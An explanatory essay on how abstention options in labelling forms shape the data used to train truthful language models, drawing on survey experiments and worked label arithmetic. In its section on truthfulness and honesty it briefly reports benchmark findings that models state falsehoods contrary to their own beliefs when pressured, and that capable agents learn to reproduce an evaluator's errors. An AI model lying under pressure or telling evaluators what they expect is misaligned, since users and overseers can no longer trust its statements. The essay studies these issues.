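# How "don't know" and "neither" labels shape the data that teach models truthfulness

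## What an abstention label records and how it becomes a training target

Developers teach language models to tell true statements from false ones partly by using statements that people have already judged. An annotator reads a claim and picks a label from a form, and the developers then train a model to reproduce the labels. They may want to build a classifier that checks claims, make a chatbot give fewer wrong answers, or find out whether a model's internal workings separate truth from falsehood. In all these projects the labels stand in for the truth, because the training procedure has no other information about which claims are true.

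The form limits what an annotator can report. Forced-choice forms offer only substantive answers, which take a position, such as true, false, agree or disagree. Other forms add an abstention category, which is any option that lets a person or a model decline to take a position, such as "don't know", "unsure", "not enough information", "neither", or "tie" when comparing two things. Pollsters have argued over such options for decades, and their arguments also apply to labelling. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Position* that labelling looks much like a web survey, with a prompt and a closed list of answers, although annotators judge long runs of similar items and usually judge something other than themselves. They add that many labelling tasks have no "skip" or "don't know" button.

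Take the claim "Cleopatra was left-handed." No surviving record settles it. An annotator might meet it on either of two forms:

| Form | Options for "Cleopatra was left-handed" |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | True / False |
| With an abstention category | True / False / Neither |

An annotator who has no grounds for calling a statement true or false must still pick one on a forced-choice form, and the finished dataset doesn't distinguish that label from the "true" she gave to "Paris is in France". If the form also offers "neither", she can use that label to put the statement in neither the true nor the false class. The dataset then shows that she abstained, but not why.

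### Five reasons for abstaining

An annotator may choose "neither" because she doesn't know the answer. Many people don't know whether Cleopatra's father was Ptolemy XII, though any encyclopaedia would confirm that he was. A "neither" label on that claim reflects the annotator's lack of knowledge, and a better-informed annotator wouldn't need it.

Sometimes the evidence supplied is insufficient. Fact-checking forms often put a passage beside the claim and ask whether the passage supports it. If the passage is about Egyptian coinage, "not enough information" is the right label for the claim about Ptolemy XII, even from a historian who knows the claim is true. The evidence for the left-handedness claim is also insufficient, but in that case no other evidence survives. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test that mixes questions a model should decline with questions it should answer, separates these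 cases. Adding the missing details makes a question with an "underspecified context" answerable, but no amount of detail helps if nobody has documented the answer.

A claim can also be ambiguous or disputed. "Cleopatra was Egyptian" is true if it means that she was born in Egypt and ruled it, but doubtful if it means that she was of Egyptian descent, since her dynasty was Macedonian Greek. An annotator who knew all the facts could still abstain because the wording is unclear, and rewording the claim would help her decide.

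Some sentences have no truth value, such as "Was Cleopatra left-handed?" or "Long live Cleopatra!", so "neither" is literally the correct label for them. They can end up in a dataset when software splits web pages into sentences.

In the remaining case, the annotator knows the answer and does not abstain, but the model lacks the knowledge. An annotator who is sure about Ptolemy XII correctly labels the claim "true". If the model's earlier training data did not contain the fact, that label trains the model to assert something for which it has no basis. Annotators cannot supply the missing abstention because the gap is in the model, so developers have to find it by testing the model, and test again whenever the model changes.

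The reason for an abstention matters because different reasons call for different remedies. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make this argument about annotation in general in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. By "impossibility" they mean insufficient evidence, and the remedy is to reprocess or filter the data. They use "ambiguity" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean that the instructions fail to determine the label. A guideline that never mentions questions would therefore produce ambiguity even when the question is clear, and the remedy is to rewrite the guideline. Confusing these sources can harm workers as well as data. Harvey and colleagues cite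 work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which managers treated all low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although the tasks were probably ambiguous or impossible. A single "neither" button doesn't record the reason for the abstention, which a manager would need to know to avoid that mistake.

Research on models runs into the same difficulty. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that learned to respond "I don't know" both to questions that cannot be answered as posed and to questions that are too hard for it, such as a very hard mathematics problem. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tries to separate the two cases afterwards. It asks a model that chose "Unknown" whether the question was too difficult or the information was insufficient, and in a separate condition it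 removes the "Unknown" option and requires one of the original answers. Both tests have limits. The first relies on the model's insight into its own output, and the second also urges the model to pay more attention and avoid mistakes, so removing the option is not the only change. Research on models also uses "abstention" more broadly than annotation forms do. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, includes refusals on grounds of possible harm, which have no bearing on whether a claim is true.

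### Truthfulness and honesty

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent truthful if its statements match the facts, and honest if they match its own beliefs. A model that believes Ptolemy XI was Cleopatra's father, and says so, is honest but wrong. If the same model answers "Ptolemy XII" because it expects a reward for that answer, it is truthful but dishonest.

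Accuracy and honesty also diverge when measured. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured models to say something false and used neutral questions on the same matter to establish what they believed. They scored accuracy by comparing the models' beliefs with the facts, and honesty by comparing their statements with their beliefs. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). The models were from early 2025 and the pressure was artificial, but the result still shows that a model can be more accurate without being more honest.

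Labels of "true" and "false" directly measure only truthfulness. They compare a model's output with what an annotator took to be the fact, and don't record what the model believes. Honesty is harder to train for, and sometimes hard even to define. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

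Abstention also fits awkwardly into the formal definition. Friedl and colleagues define an answer as honest if and only if it names the value that the agent considers most probable. Roughly one person in ten is left-handed, so a model that knew only this would have to answer "false" to "Cleopatra was left-handed" to count as honest. "I can't tell" would not count, because it is not one of the possible values. This simplification suits a proof but not a labelling form, where the purpose of an extra button is to separate "probably false" from "false".

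### How people answer when they cannot tell

Satisficing means giving an answer that looks acceptable to avoid the work of finding the best one. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, contrasts it with careful answering, in which a person interprets the question, searches memory, combines the results into a judgment and matches that judgment to one of the options. In weak satisficing, the person goes through all four steps less thoroughly. In strong satisficing, she skips the memory search and the judgment and picks whatever looks defensible. Krosnick names three causes: low ability, low motivation and a difficult task. An annotator labelling her four-hundredth claim of the day, in a field she never studied, may well be affected by all three. An abstention category can then let her avoid the work of judging the claim, which is why survey researchers have run experiments on whether to offer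 one. Opinions differ on how much this concern applies to labelling. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), whose annotators marked each digit from 0 to 9 as "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for every image, states that "unsure" does not encourage satisficing. Eckman and colleagues lean the same way but call the evidence preliminary, which seems the safer conclusion.

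Acquiescence is the tendency to answer "agree", "yes" or "true" whatever the content. Krosnick puts the average effect at about 10%. In seven studies that gave people both a statement and its reversal, an average of 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. Politeness may explain some of this, and people may also look first for reasons to agree and tire before they get to reasons to disagree. The most relevant finding for true/false labelling is that people who say they are guessing choose "true" more often than "false". On this evidence, stuck annotators' guesses would skew a large dataset toward "true" instead of cancelling out.

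A non-attitude is an opinion that someone reports without having one, often because the question pressed for it. Krosnick notes that people will give opinions about obscure and even fictitious things, and that far fewer do so when the form explicitly offers "no opinion". The idea draws heavily on a study that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. One interpretation was that just 20 to 30% of the public held true attitudes and the rest declined to answer or answered at random. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* re-examined the interviews and rejected that interpretation, because people who have an attitude can still give different answers over time. The dispute over numbers matters less for factual claims, which have answers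 whatever the annotator thinks, but an annotator who has no belief about a claim can still supply one because the form asks for it. Conversely, people who choose "no opinion" are often ambivalent, unsure what the question means, or convinced that only experts may answer, so an abstention is weak evidence that the person had nothing to report.

### Why a classifier learns label frequencies

These habits reach the model through the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. The usual choice for a classifier is cross-entropy, which penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that the annotator chose. Suppose that a fraction q of the labels on some input are "true" and the rest are "false", and that the model gives "true" a probability p. The average loss is

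L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The derivative of the loss is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which equals zero only when p = q. The loss rises on both sides of this point, so it is the minimum. The model therefore does best by outputting the frequency of each label given the input, whether or not the annotators were right.

The result holds for any number of labels. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves as a lemma that, within each context, the distribution that minimises cross-entropy is the histogram of observed outcomes. *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) derives the same result by setting a derivative to zero, which gives the average of the labels attached to an input as the optimum. *Causality Detection using Multiple Annotation Decisions* (2022) applies the result to a dataset in which several experts voted on each sentence. The loss is lowest when the prediction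 equals the share of experts who agreed on the label. That paper treats the result partly as a nuisance and modifies the loss to push the output back towards a single correct answer.

In most datasets each claim appears once, with one label, so "frequency given the input" means frequency among the claims that the model treats alike. If a model can distinguish undeterminable claims from other claims, it will learn the label frequencies for the undeterminable ones. Otherwise, its predictions for them will also reflect the labels of other claims. A model with enough capacity to memorise the training set may reproduce the annotator's guess for each claim.

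### A thousand claims

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 claims, of which 400 are true, 400 are false and 200 are undeterminable in the way that the claim about Cleopatra's hand is. Annotators get the decidable claims right whenever they give a substantive answer. Under forced choice, they say "true" 60% of the time when they cannot tell. (That figure is an assumption. The research on acquiescence supports its direction better than its size.)

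The undeterminable claims collect 120 labels of "true" and 80 of "false", so the full dataset has 520 "true" labels and 480 "false" and looks balanced. A model that can recognise undeterminable claims learns to give each of them a 0.6 probability of truth. This is far too high for "Cleopatra was left-handed", since the base rate of left-handedness alone would suggest about 0.1. The 0.6 measures how often annotators say "true" when they can't determine the answer, but nobody reading the output could distinguish it from the 0.6 that a well-informed model would give to a claim that the evidence mildly favours.

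The problem gets worse if the developers turn probabilities into verdicts with a cut-off at 0.5. The model then answers "true" to all 200 undeterminable claims, even though annotators chose "true" only 60% of the time.

Friedl and colleagues prove a related, more general result. If an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent (one that acts optimally under any shift in its environment) comes to simulate the evaluator, giving the answers that the evaluator would take to be true. This result fits the example only loosely, because their evaluator always gives its best guess, while stuck annotators partly guess at random. But a model can learn a systematic bias in the labels as it learns any other pattern, and a more capable model should learn it more accurately.

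Suppose the developers now add a "neither" option. Annotators use it for all 200 undeterminable claims, but some who are tired or lack the knowledge to judge also use it for 10% of the decidable claims, 40 true and 40 false. Of the 280 "neither" labels, 80 (29%) are wrong. The remaining 360 "true" and 360 "false" labels are all correct. The option has removed 200 groundless labels but added 80 needless abstentions.

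Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends heavily on how common undeterminable claims are. With U undeterminable claims, D decidable ones and an absorption rate a, the share of neither labels that are wrong is aD/(U + aD). If only 50 of the same thousand claims are undeterminable, instead of 200, and the rate stays at 10%, then 95 of the 145 neither labels are wrong. In a dataset where nearly every claim is decidable, the "neither" class consists mostly of decidable claims that tired annotators left unresolved.

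The developers still have to decide what to do with the 280 labels. They can keep them as a third class, drop them, or merge them into "false". If the mistaken abstentions fall evenly across the decidable claims, the model learns these probabilities:

| Treatment | 200 undeterminable claims | 400 true claims | 400 false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, for comparison | true 0.6, false 0.4 | true 1.0 | false 1.0 |
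| Keep "neither" as a class | neither 1.0 | true 0.9, neither 0.1 | false 0.9, neither 0.1 |
| Drop the neither labels | no target | true 1.0 (from 360 labels) | false 1.0 (from 360 labels) |
| Merge them into "false" | false 1.0 | true 0.9, false 0.1 | false 1.0 |

Keeping the class looks best here, and three-way truth probes take this approach. These are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and sort statements into true, false and neither. If the model reports its most probable label, the 80 mistakes don't change its verdicts, because 0.9 is greater than 0.1 on every decidable claim. This assumes that the mistakes are spread evenly. Satisficing theory predicts otherwise, since people take shortcuts more often when the task is hard. If all 80 mistaken abstentions are on organic chemistry, for example, the model can learn to answer "neither" to organic chemistry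 claims in general. This is over-abstention, declining to answer when a correct answer was available.

Dropping the labels leaves 720 claims and no errors, but the loss then contains no term for undeterminable claims, so training doesn't determine how the model responds to them. Its output might settle near 0.5, or it might just as easily give "Cleopatra was left-handed" 0.95 because the claim resembles true biographical ones. The model has only two outputs, so it favors one of them unless it lands exactly at 0.5, and if the developers also drop such claims from the test set, they can't measure which one it favors. This may do little harm for sentences with no truth value, because few people will ask a model whether "Long live Cleopatra!" is true, but users do ask about things that nobody knows.

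Merging produces 360 labels of "true" and 640 of "false". Of the 640, 240 are wrong: the 200 undeterminable claims and 40 true ones. The other 40 absorbed claims were false, so merging labels them correctly. The model learns to label both "Cleopatra was left-handed" and "Cleopatra was not left-handed" as false, since nobody can settle either, but they cannot both be false. If the merged class instead means "not shown to be true", the 200 undeterminable claims belong in it and only 40 errors remain. The classifier could then reasonably filter what a chatbot may assert, but the other 200 errors return if someone downstream reads the class as "false".

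## Survey experiments that offer or omit "don't know"

The example of the thousand claims assumed that annotators would use "neither" for every undeterminable claim and for 10% of the decidable ones. Survey researchers have measured comparable rates among people who answer polls. They ask two randomly chosen groups the same question but offer "don't know" to only one, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from offering the option.

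Survey researchers run these experiments because two theories disagree about who chooses "don't know". In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse proposed that these people have no real opinion, only "non-attitudes", and would otherwise answer more or less at random. If he was right, offering "don't know" removes meaningless answers, and the remaining answers should be more stable and more confident. They should also be further from an even split, because random answers to a two-way question pull the total towards 50–50. The other theory is that many people who choose "don't know" do have an opinion but are satisficing, which means choosing an acceptable answer to save effort. In that case, offering the option loses real answers and improves nothing, since the people who choose it would have answered much like everyone else.

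Both theories predict more "don't know" answers when the form offers that option, especially on hard questions and among people who know little. Counting those answers can't settle the dispute, so researchers have to examine the substantive answers that remain.

### Nine experiments in household surveys

In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) reported nine experiments that offered or omitted a no-opinion option. The experiments were part of three household surveys, conducted face to face or by telephone around 1990. People with little education chose the option more often than others, as did people who put little effort into their answers. People also chose it more often for questions late in the interview, and when they answered secretly instead of aloud.

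Low education fits either theory, because people with less schooling may have fewer opinions about policy. The effect of timing is better evidence for satisficing. People don't know less about a subject because it comes up late in an interview, so as long as the late questions were no harder than the early ones, fatigue, not ignorance, explains the increase.

Krosnick and colleagues then tested the quality of the answers in two ways. They checked whether people gave the same answer when asked again later, since people who guess often don't. They also varied the content of a question and checked whether the answers changed, as they should if people were thinking about the question. If offering "don't know" had been removing meaningless answers, the groups without that option should have done worse on both tests. Those groups did no worse, and Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering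 the option might prevent researchers from recording some meaningful opinions.

Many survey organisations adopted that advice. The General Social Survey, a long-running American study, omits "don't know" from attitude questions that people answer on their own, but lets them skip questions. Labelling tools with a "skip" button but no "unsure" label also depend on people skipping when they have nothing to report.

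### The experiment on Prolific

In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested this assumption online. They recruited 4,810 Americans from Prolific, a panel from which AI developers also recruit annotators, and asked whether they supported or opposed eight policies. The researchers told everyone beforehand that they could skip any question. Half also saw "don't know" below the two substantive answers.

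People who could only skip did so 10 times in 19,240 answers, or 0.05% of the time. In the group that was also offered "don't know", people skipped or chose that option 2,868 times, or 15% of the time. Their rate was about 6% on the minimum wage, 20% on capital gains tax and 38.5% on the estate tax. The sample was split in half at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from a difference in how many people had views. A skip button was therefore no substitute for a visible "don't know" option. Later in the survey, the researchers repeated three of the questions and swapped which group was offered "don't know". One person who had chosen it on the estate tax, and then found it missing, wrote to them that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

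Offering "don't know" also raised confidence among those who gave a substantive answer, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and by 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as support for Converse, because satisficing theory gives no reason to expect people who avoid the effort of answering to be less confident than people who make it. But satisficing could also explain the result. People avoid effort more when a question is hard, and a weakly held opinion is harder to retrieve than a strong one, so the least confident people could be the most likely to choose "don't know".

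A confidence rating would not have replaced the "don't know" option either. On the estate tax, 79% of those who answered said they were fairly or extremely sure, although 38.5% of people chose "don't know" when it was offered. So some people who would have chosen "don't know" must have said they were sure of their answer.

The two theories differ most clearly over the balance of opinion. Averaged over the eight policies, offering "don't know" moved that balance only 1 percentage point away from an even split, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Satisficing theory predicts roughly this result. But the effect varied with how much people knew about politics. Among those who got at most one of five factual questions right, the option shifted opinion by 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill, 7.2 on abortion and 10 on the estate tax. The best-informed people hardly moved on those three policies.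 The least informed split almost evenly over the estate tax without the option, but when it was offered, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax.

These subgroup results are suggestive, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for testing eight policies, and on three of the eight the least informed respondents did not move in the predicted direction. Still, three of the eight tests fell below the usual 5% threshold, more than chance would normally produce. Satisficing seems to explain most abstentions by well-informed people on familiar issues, while Converse's theory seems to explain more of what happens when people know little and the issue is obscure.

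### How many abstainers would have guessed

Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that 37% of the people who would have chosen "don't know" answered at random when they couldn't, and that the rest had a preference. A short calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Let d be the share of people who choose "don't know" when they see it, and r the fraction of those people who guess when they don't. Let m be the support for a policy among people who answer with the option visible. Assume that guessers split evenly and that the other would-be abstainers have the same average preference as everyone else. Support without the option is then

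c = (1 − dr)m + dr/2,

which rearranges to

r = (m − c) / (d(m − ½)).

Average support without the option was 67.3%, the shift was about 1 point and d was 15%. This gives r = 0.01 / (0.15 × 0.183), or about 36%, close to the published estimate. But the estimate depends on the size of the shift, which could plausibly be zero, making r zero, or large enough to make r around three quarters. The published figures for subgroups differ more clearly, with 73% of would-be abstainers guessing among the least informed and 4% among the best informed.

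The assumption that guessers split evenly may also fail. Among the least informed, 56% chose "don't know" on the estate tax. If all such people had guessed and split evenly when the option was missing, support for keeping the tax would have risen from 39% to about 45%, but it rose to about 49%. The extra 4 points may be chance, since only about 190 of the least informed people gave a substantive answer with the option visible, or people without an opinion may have leaned towards keeping the tax.

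The same arithmetic helps reconcile this experiment with the one from the 1990s. If 15% of people would abstain and 37% of those would guess, guesses make up 5.5% of all answers on a form without the option. Suppose people with a real opinion repeat their answer 80% of the time and guessers 50%. The guesses would then lower overall consistency from 80% to 78.3%. An experiment would need more than 9,000 people in each group to reliably detect a drop that small. Krosnick and colleagues' finding that quality did not suffer is therefore good evidence against widespread guessing, but it doesn't rule out a modest amount, concentrated among people who know least.

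When a form offers more than two answers but no "don't know", people without an opinion can choose a mild or middle answer. Pew Research Center (2023), in *How adding a "Don't know" response option can affect cross-national survey results*, asked Americans how much confidence they had in Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister. Without a way to abstain, 34% chose "some confidence" and 42% "not too much confidence". When half the sample could also choose "never heard of this person", those shares fell by 14 and 17 points, while the shares with "a lot of confidence" or none at all barely changed. In Australia, 47% rated Chinese universities "average" on a form without "not sure", and 33% did so on a form with it. Many of the mild answers had come from people who would rather have abstained. If a developer collects truth ratings on a scale without a "don't know" option, some "probably true"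 ratings could likewise come from people who have no opinion, not a weak belief.

### Questions with right answers

Factual survey questions are closer than opinion questions to the work of an annotator who labels claims true or false. They also have correct answers, so researchers can check whether people who said "don't know" could have answered correctly. Researchers disagree about whether these people know more than they report. Jeffery Mondak, a political scientist, argued in a series of articles that willingness to guess depends partly on personality. In his account, cautious people say "don't know" to things they half know, while bold people guess and are sometimes right, so a survey that offers the option underestimates what cautious people know. Mondak recommended leaving the option out, as educational testers do.

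In *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"*, Luskin and Bullock (2011) randomly varied whether a survey encouraged or discouraged "don't know" answers, to test whether people who give them are hiding knowledge. If they are, then when pushed to answer, they should get more questions right than they would by guessing. Luskin and Bullock found no evidence of this in live interviews.

Lucky guesses can account for many correct answers. *A Measurement Gap?* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) reports that people got 60.7% of the questions right when the survey discouraged "don't know", but that the figure falls to 47.1% after a correction for guessing. The correction treats every wrong answer as an unlucky guess and subtracts one correct answer as a lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones, where k is the number of options. On a true/false form, it subtracts one correct answer for each wrong one, so if a group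 gets 80% right and 20% wrong, probably 60% know the answer. The correction subtracts too much when people are confidently wrong, because it counts their errors as guesses.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2008), Sturgis, Allum and Smith offered people a "don't know" option, then asked those who chose it for their best guess. The guesses were no better than chance. In *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (2015), Jessee found that people who say "don't know" tend to know less about politics than people who give a wrong answer, whatever their personality type. In the *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, Cor and Sood estimate the share of people who know a fact but still mark "don't know" at roughly 3%, based on several earlier studies.

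In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 claims were undeterminable. If every annotator knew the answers to the other 800, the decidable claims, and that same 3% still chose "neither", 24 of the "neither" labels would be mistaken, or 11%, instead of 80, or 29%. Real annotators would abstain more often, because they wouldn't know the answers to some decidable claims. Those extra abstentions would be honest, but they would still leave decidable claims without a true or false label.

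In the largest of these experiments, reported in *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses*, Ghassim surveyed more than 32,000 people in ten countries in 2021. Offering "don't know" raised non-response most on knowledge questions. Correct answers fell as a share of all responses but rose as a share of substantive ones. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose 100 people judge a true claim, and 60 know the answer while 40 have no idea. When they can abstain, 30 of the 40 do so, along with 2 of the 60.

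| | Right | Wrong | "Don't know" | Right, as a share of substantive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 80 | 20 | – | 80% |
| "Don't know" offered | 63 | 5 | 32 | 93% |

The "don't know" option removed 17 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Of the 17 right answers, 15 were lucky guesses, and only two came from people who knew the answer. The 15 right guesses and 15 wrong ones together held no information about the claim. For a developer who can afford to collect more labels, the bottom row is better training data.

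Ghassim suggests that accuracy may also be higher because people who can say "don't know" are less likely to cheat by looking up the answer. This helps pollsters measure what people already know, but developers usually want annotators to look up answers they don't know, such as who Cleopatra's father was. If the option makes annotators less likely to search, developers would lose correct labels, which the survey literature doesn't count as a loss.

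### Guesses that lean one way

Random guesses cancel out over many people, but Shen and colleagues give reason to doubt that people who don't know an answer guess at random. In 2017 they recruited 1,253 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people are paid to do small online tasks, including data labelling. Everyone answered nine questions on topics that divide American political parties, such as where Barack Obama was born and whether vaccines are safe. On forms without "don't know", people were 35 to 38 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. On forms that offered the option and asked people not to guess, the gap was 21 to 22 points.

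Almost all the lost correct answers came from people whom the truth suited. On the form that added the option and the new instructions but kept the background information in the questions, correct answers fell by 17 points among these people and did not fall among those whom the truth didn't suit. Guessing in favour of one's own party can explain this pattern. Such a guess is right only when the truth suits the guesser's party, so removing it lowers the score only in that case. Hidden knowledge can't easily explain it, since people who know an unwelcome fact should hide it at least as often as people who know a welcome one.

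The experiment introduced the "don't know" option and the instruction not to guess together, so it can't separate their effects. The partisan gap shrank by about 40%. John Bullock, Luskin's co-author, described a stronger effect after reviewing several studies of the same question. He told Northwestern IPR in *How does partisanship shape voters' perception of the facts?* that even slight encouragement to say "I don't know" makes the gap collapse.

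### Opinions about things that do not exist

Surveys about invented topics come closest to the undeterminable claim, because nobody can give a substantive answer from knowledge. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, asked 1,288 members of a German online panel whether they viewed various organisations positively or negatively. Six of the organisations did not exist. Half the respondents saw a "don't know" option. The others could skip a question, but the form didn't point this out.

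| Invented organisation | Gave an opinion, no visible option | Gave an opinion, "don't know" shown | Positive / negative, no visible option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 85% | 64% | 69% / 17% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% | 65% / 13% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% | 33% / 33% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% | 43% / 22% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% | 39% / 20% |
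| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 39% | 8% | 23% / 17% |

(The percentages are rounded, so some don't add up exactly.)

Between 15% and 61% of these Germans moved on without answering, depending on the organisation, a far higher rate than among the Americans on Prolific. The reason is hard to identify because the two studies differed in several ways, including the panel and the subject. Even with this much skipping, the visible option removed many opinions that the chance to skip had not. In an American experiment from 1983 that Andersen and colleagues cite, the option cut the share of respondents giving an opinion about an invented topic from about 30% to 10%.

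Even when offered "don't know", nearly two thirds of respondents gave an opinion about the Environmental Court. The thousand-claim example assumed that annotators would recognise every undeterminable claim and label it "neither", which looks optimistic for claims that sound familiar. If they missed some, a model would still learn groundless verdicts from a form that offers "neither", mostly on the claims that sound most plausible.

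The answers also depended on the name. Positive opinions of the Environmental Court outnumbered negative ones by four to one, while opinions of the German Nuclear Forum were evenly split. The Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation, whose name gives no clue to its purpose, attracted the fewest opinions. Survey researchers have long read such patterns as evidence that people work out what an unfamiliar thing might be and then judge their own interpretation. Andersen and colleagues conclude instead that people react hastily to the words, a form of weak satisficing, because responses took about three seconds on average and quicker ones were more likely to contain an opinion. Their evidence is weaker for slow responses, which were rare, and the chance of an opinion seemed to rise again among the slowest people.

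Satisficing can therefore be used to argue for or against offering "don't know". A tired person can choose "don't know" to avoid thinking about a question she could answer, or "positive" to avoid noticing that she doesn't know the answer. The quickest acceptable answer depends on the form and on what she expects to happen after she clicks.

### Paid annotators

Annotators' expectations may explain why Mechanical Turk workers behaved differently from other respondents. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on three online platforms. They again found no knowledge hidden behind "don't know" on a large academic election survey or on Google Surveys, but they did find it on Mechanical Turk. They attribute this to experience, since workers there regularly meet attention checks and other quality controls and learn to avoid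 errors.

That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a difference between platforms whose members also differ in other ways. Shen and colleagues' results, also from Mechanical Turk, fit it poorly, because workers who knew an unwelcome fact reported it about as often whether or not they were offered "don't know". Their estimate has a margin of about plus or minus 4 points, so they could have missed a small amount of hidden knowledge.

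If Brown and Pope are right, their finding matters more for labelling than the reassuring results from ordinary polls, because an annotator, unlike a poll respondent, may lose pay or further work if her labels disagree with a reference answer or with other annotators. If abstaining carries no such risk, it is the safe choice whenever she is less than certain, and she will mark "unsure" on claims she would have judged correctly. If managers also penalise abstentions, or pay by the item and make abstaining slower, she has reason to guess. The 15% rate on Prolific can't predict either case, because that survey didn't reward correct answers. A University of Delaware thesis, *Examining the effect of allowing an escape hatch in question scales*, gives another reason not to apply one rate to new tasks. It randomly added "don't know" to six scales, some of them true/false, for 1,520 people, and the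 effects differed across scales and formats.

The skipping result probably transfers better to annotation. It came from a panel that supplies annotators, using the kind of web form they work with. It also concerns whether people notice and use an option to skip, which should depend little on the subject. A project that lets annotators skip but shows no "unsure" label should not treat a low skip rate as a sign that they could judge nearly everything. The effect of fatigue should transfer too, and may be larger, because annotators judge many more items in a sitting than poll respondents do. Developers can check for it by shuffling the order of the claims and comparing abstention rates early and late in a session.

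The share of annotators who abstain on a claim may also show how much to trust the labels from the rest. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, compared 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share of people who said "don't know" explained about half the variation in average confidence among those who answered. If the same holds for claims, then when four annotators in ten abstain, the "true" labels from the other six deserve less trust, even if all six agree. Developers would lose this signal if they deleted abstentions before counting votes, and they can't get it if only one annotator labels each claim.

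A follow-up question can recover some of the answers lost when a survey offers "don't know". In the same ten countries, Ghassim prompted people who had left a question blank, and reports in *The effects of interactive requests* that the prompts produced more answers without making them worse. Sturgis and colleagues recorded the abstention before asking for a guess, which suits labelling better. Developers can use this design to check the guesses of annotators who chose "unsure" on claims with known answers. If the guesses are right more often than chance, the annotators are withholding knowledge and the developers can use the guesses. If the guesses are no better than chance, as in the survey, the developers should keep the "unsure" labels and discard the guesses.

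## What people mean when they choose the middle answer

People with no opinion can also choose the middle of a scale, if the form offers an option such as "neither agree nor disagree". Analysts usually treat that answer as a moderate opinion and give it the middle score when they turn answers into numbers. That score is wrong for anyone who chose the answer because they had no opinion, and the data don't show who those people are.

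*Middle Alternatives Revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) asked people who had chosen the middle answer what they meant by it. The polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed 3,113 people in Britain face to face in the spring of 2008 and asked each person one of three questions, picked at random. The questions covered the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology to Britain, and whether the advantages of genetically modified (GM) foods outweigh the dangers. The researchers chose obscure topics so that many people would have no opinion. Each question came with a card listing five answers, with a "neither" option in the middle. "Don't know" was not on the card, but interviewers recorded it if people said it.

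Anyone who chose "neither" then heard a second question with three answers: "I don't really have an opinion on this issue", an opinion "right in the middle", or neither of those. People who gave the third answer explained it in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations.

| Question | Chose "neither" | Of these, had no opinion | Of these, held a middle view | No opinion in whole sample, before and after the follow-up |
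|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 30% | 79% | 18% | 29% → 52% |
| Nanotechnology | 12% | 84% | 13% | 30% → 40% |
| GM foods | 27% | 69% | 26% | 18% → 37% |

(The remaining 3 to 5% gave no clear reason.)

A hidden don't know is a middle answer from someone who has no opinion but doesn't say so. On all three questions, hidden don't knows far outnumbered real middle views. Among people who gave one of the five answers about the Commission, 42% were in the middle and 38% were dissatisfied. After Sturgis and colleagues removed the hidden don't knows and the unclear cases, 12% were in the middle and 59% were dissatisfied.

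The recoding also affected a statistical model of who was satisfied with the Commission. Before the recoding, men and people interested in politics were significantly more satisfied than others. Afterwards, neither difference was significant. The estimate for political interest barely changed, though, and lost significance mainly because the sample shrank from 735 people to 479. The estimate for men fell by about 40%, but it had a wide margin of error both before and after the recoding.

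### Why "neither" fits two kinds of people

People who answer "neither agree nor disagree" to a statement about GM foods may have thought about the subject and come down exactly in the middle, or they may never have thought about it. The answer is true of both groups, since neither agrees or disagrees, so even the second group can choose it without lying or being careless.

"Keep things as they are" is different because it names a policy, and someone with no opinion doesn't support it. Sturgis and colleagues call such options substantive midpoints and expect fewer hidden don't knows among the people who choose them. They cite experiments from around 1980 in which offering a substantive midpoint changed the share of "don't know" answers by about 2 percentage points, a difference that could have been chance.

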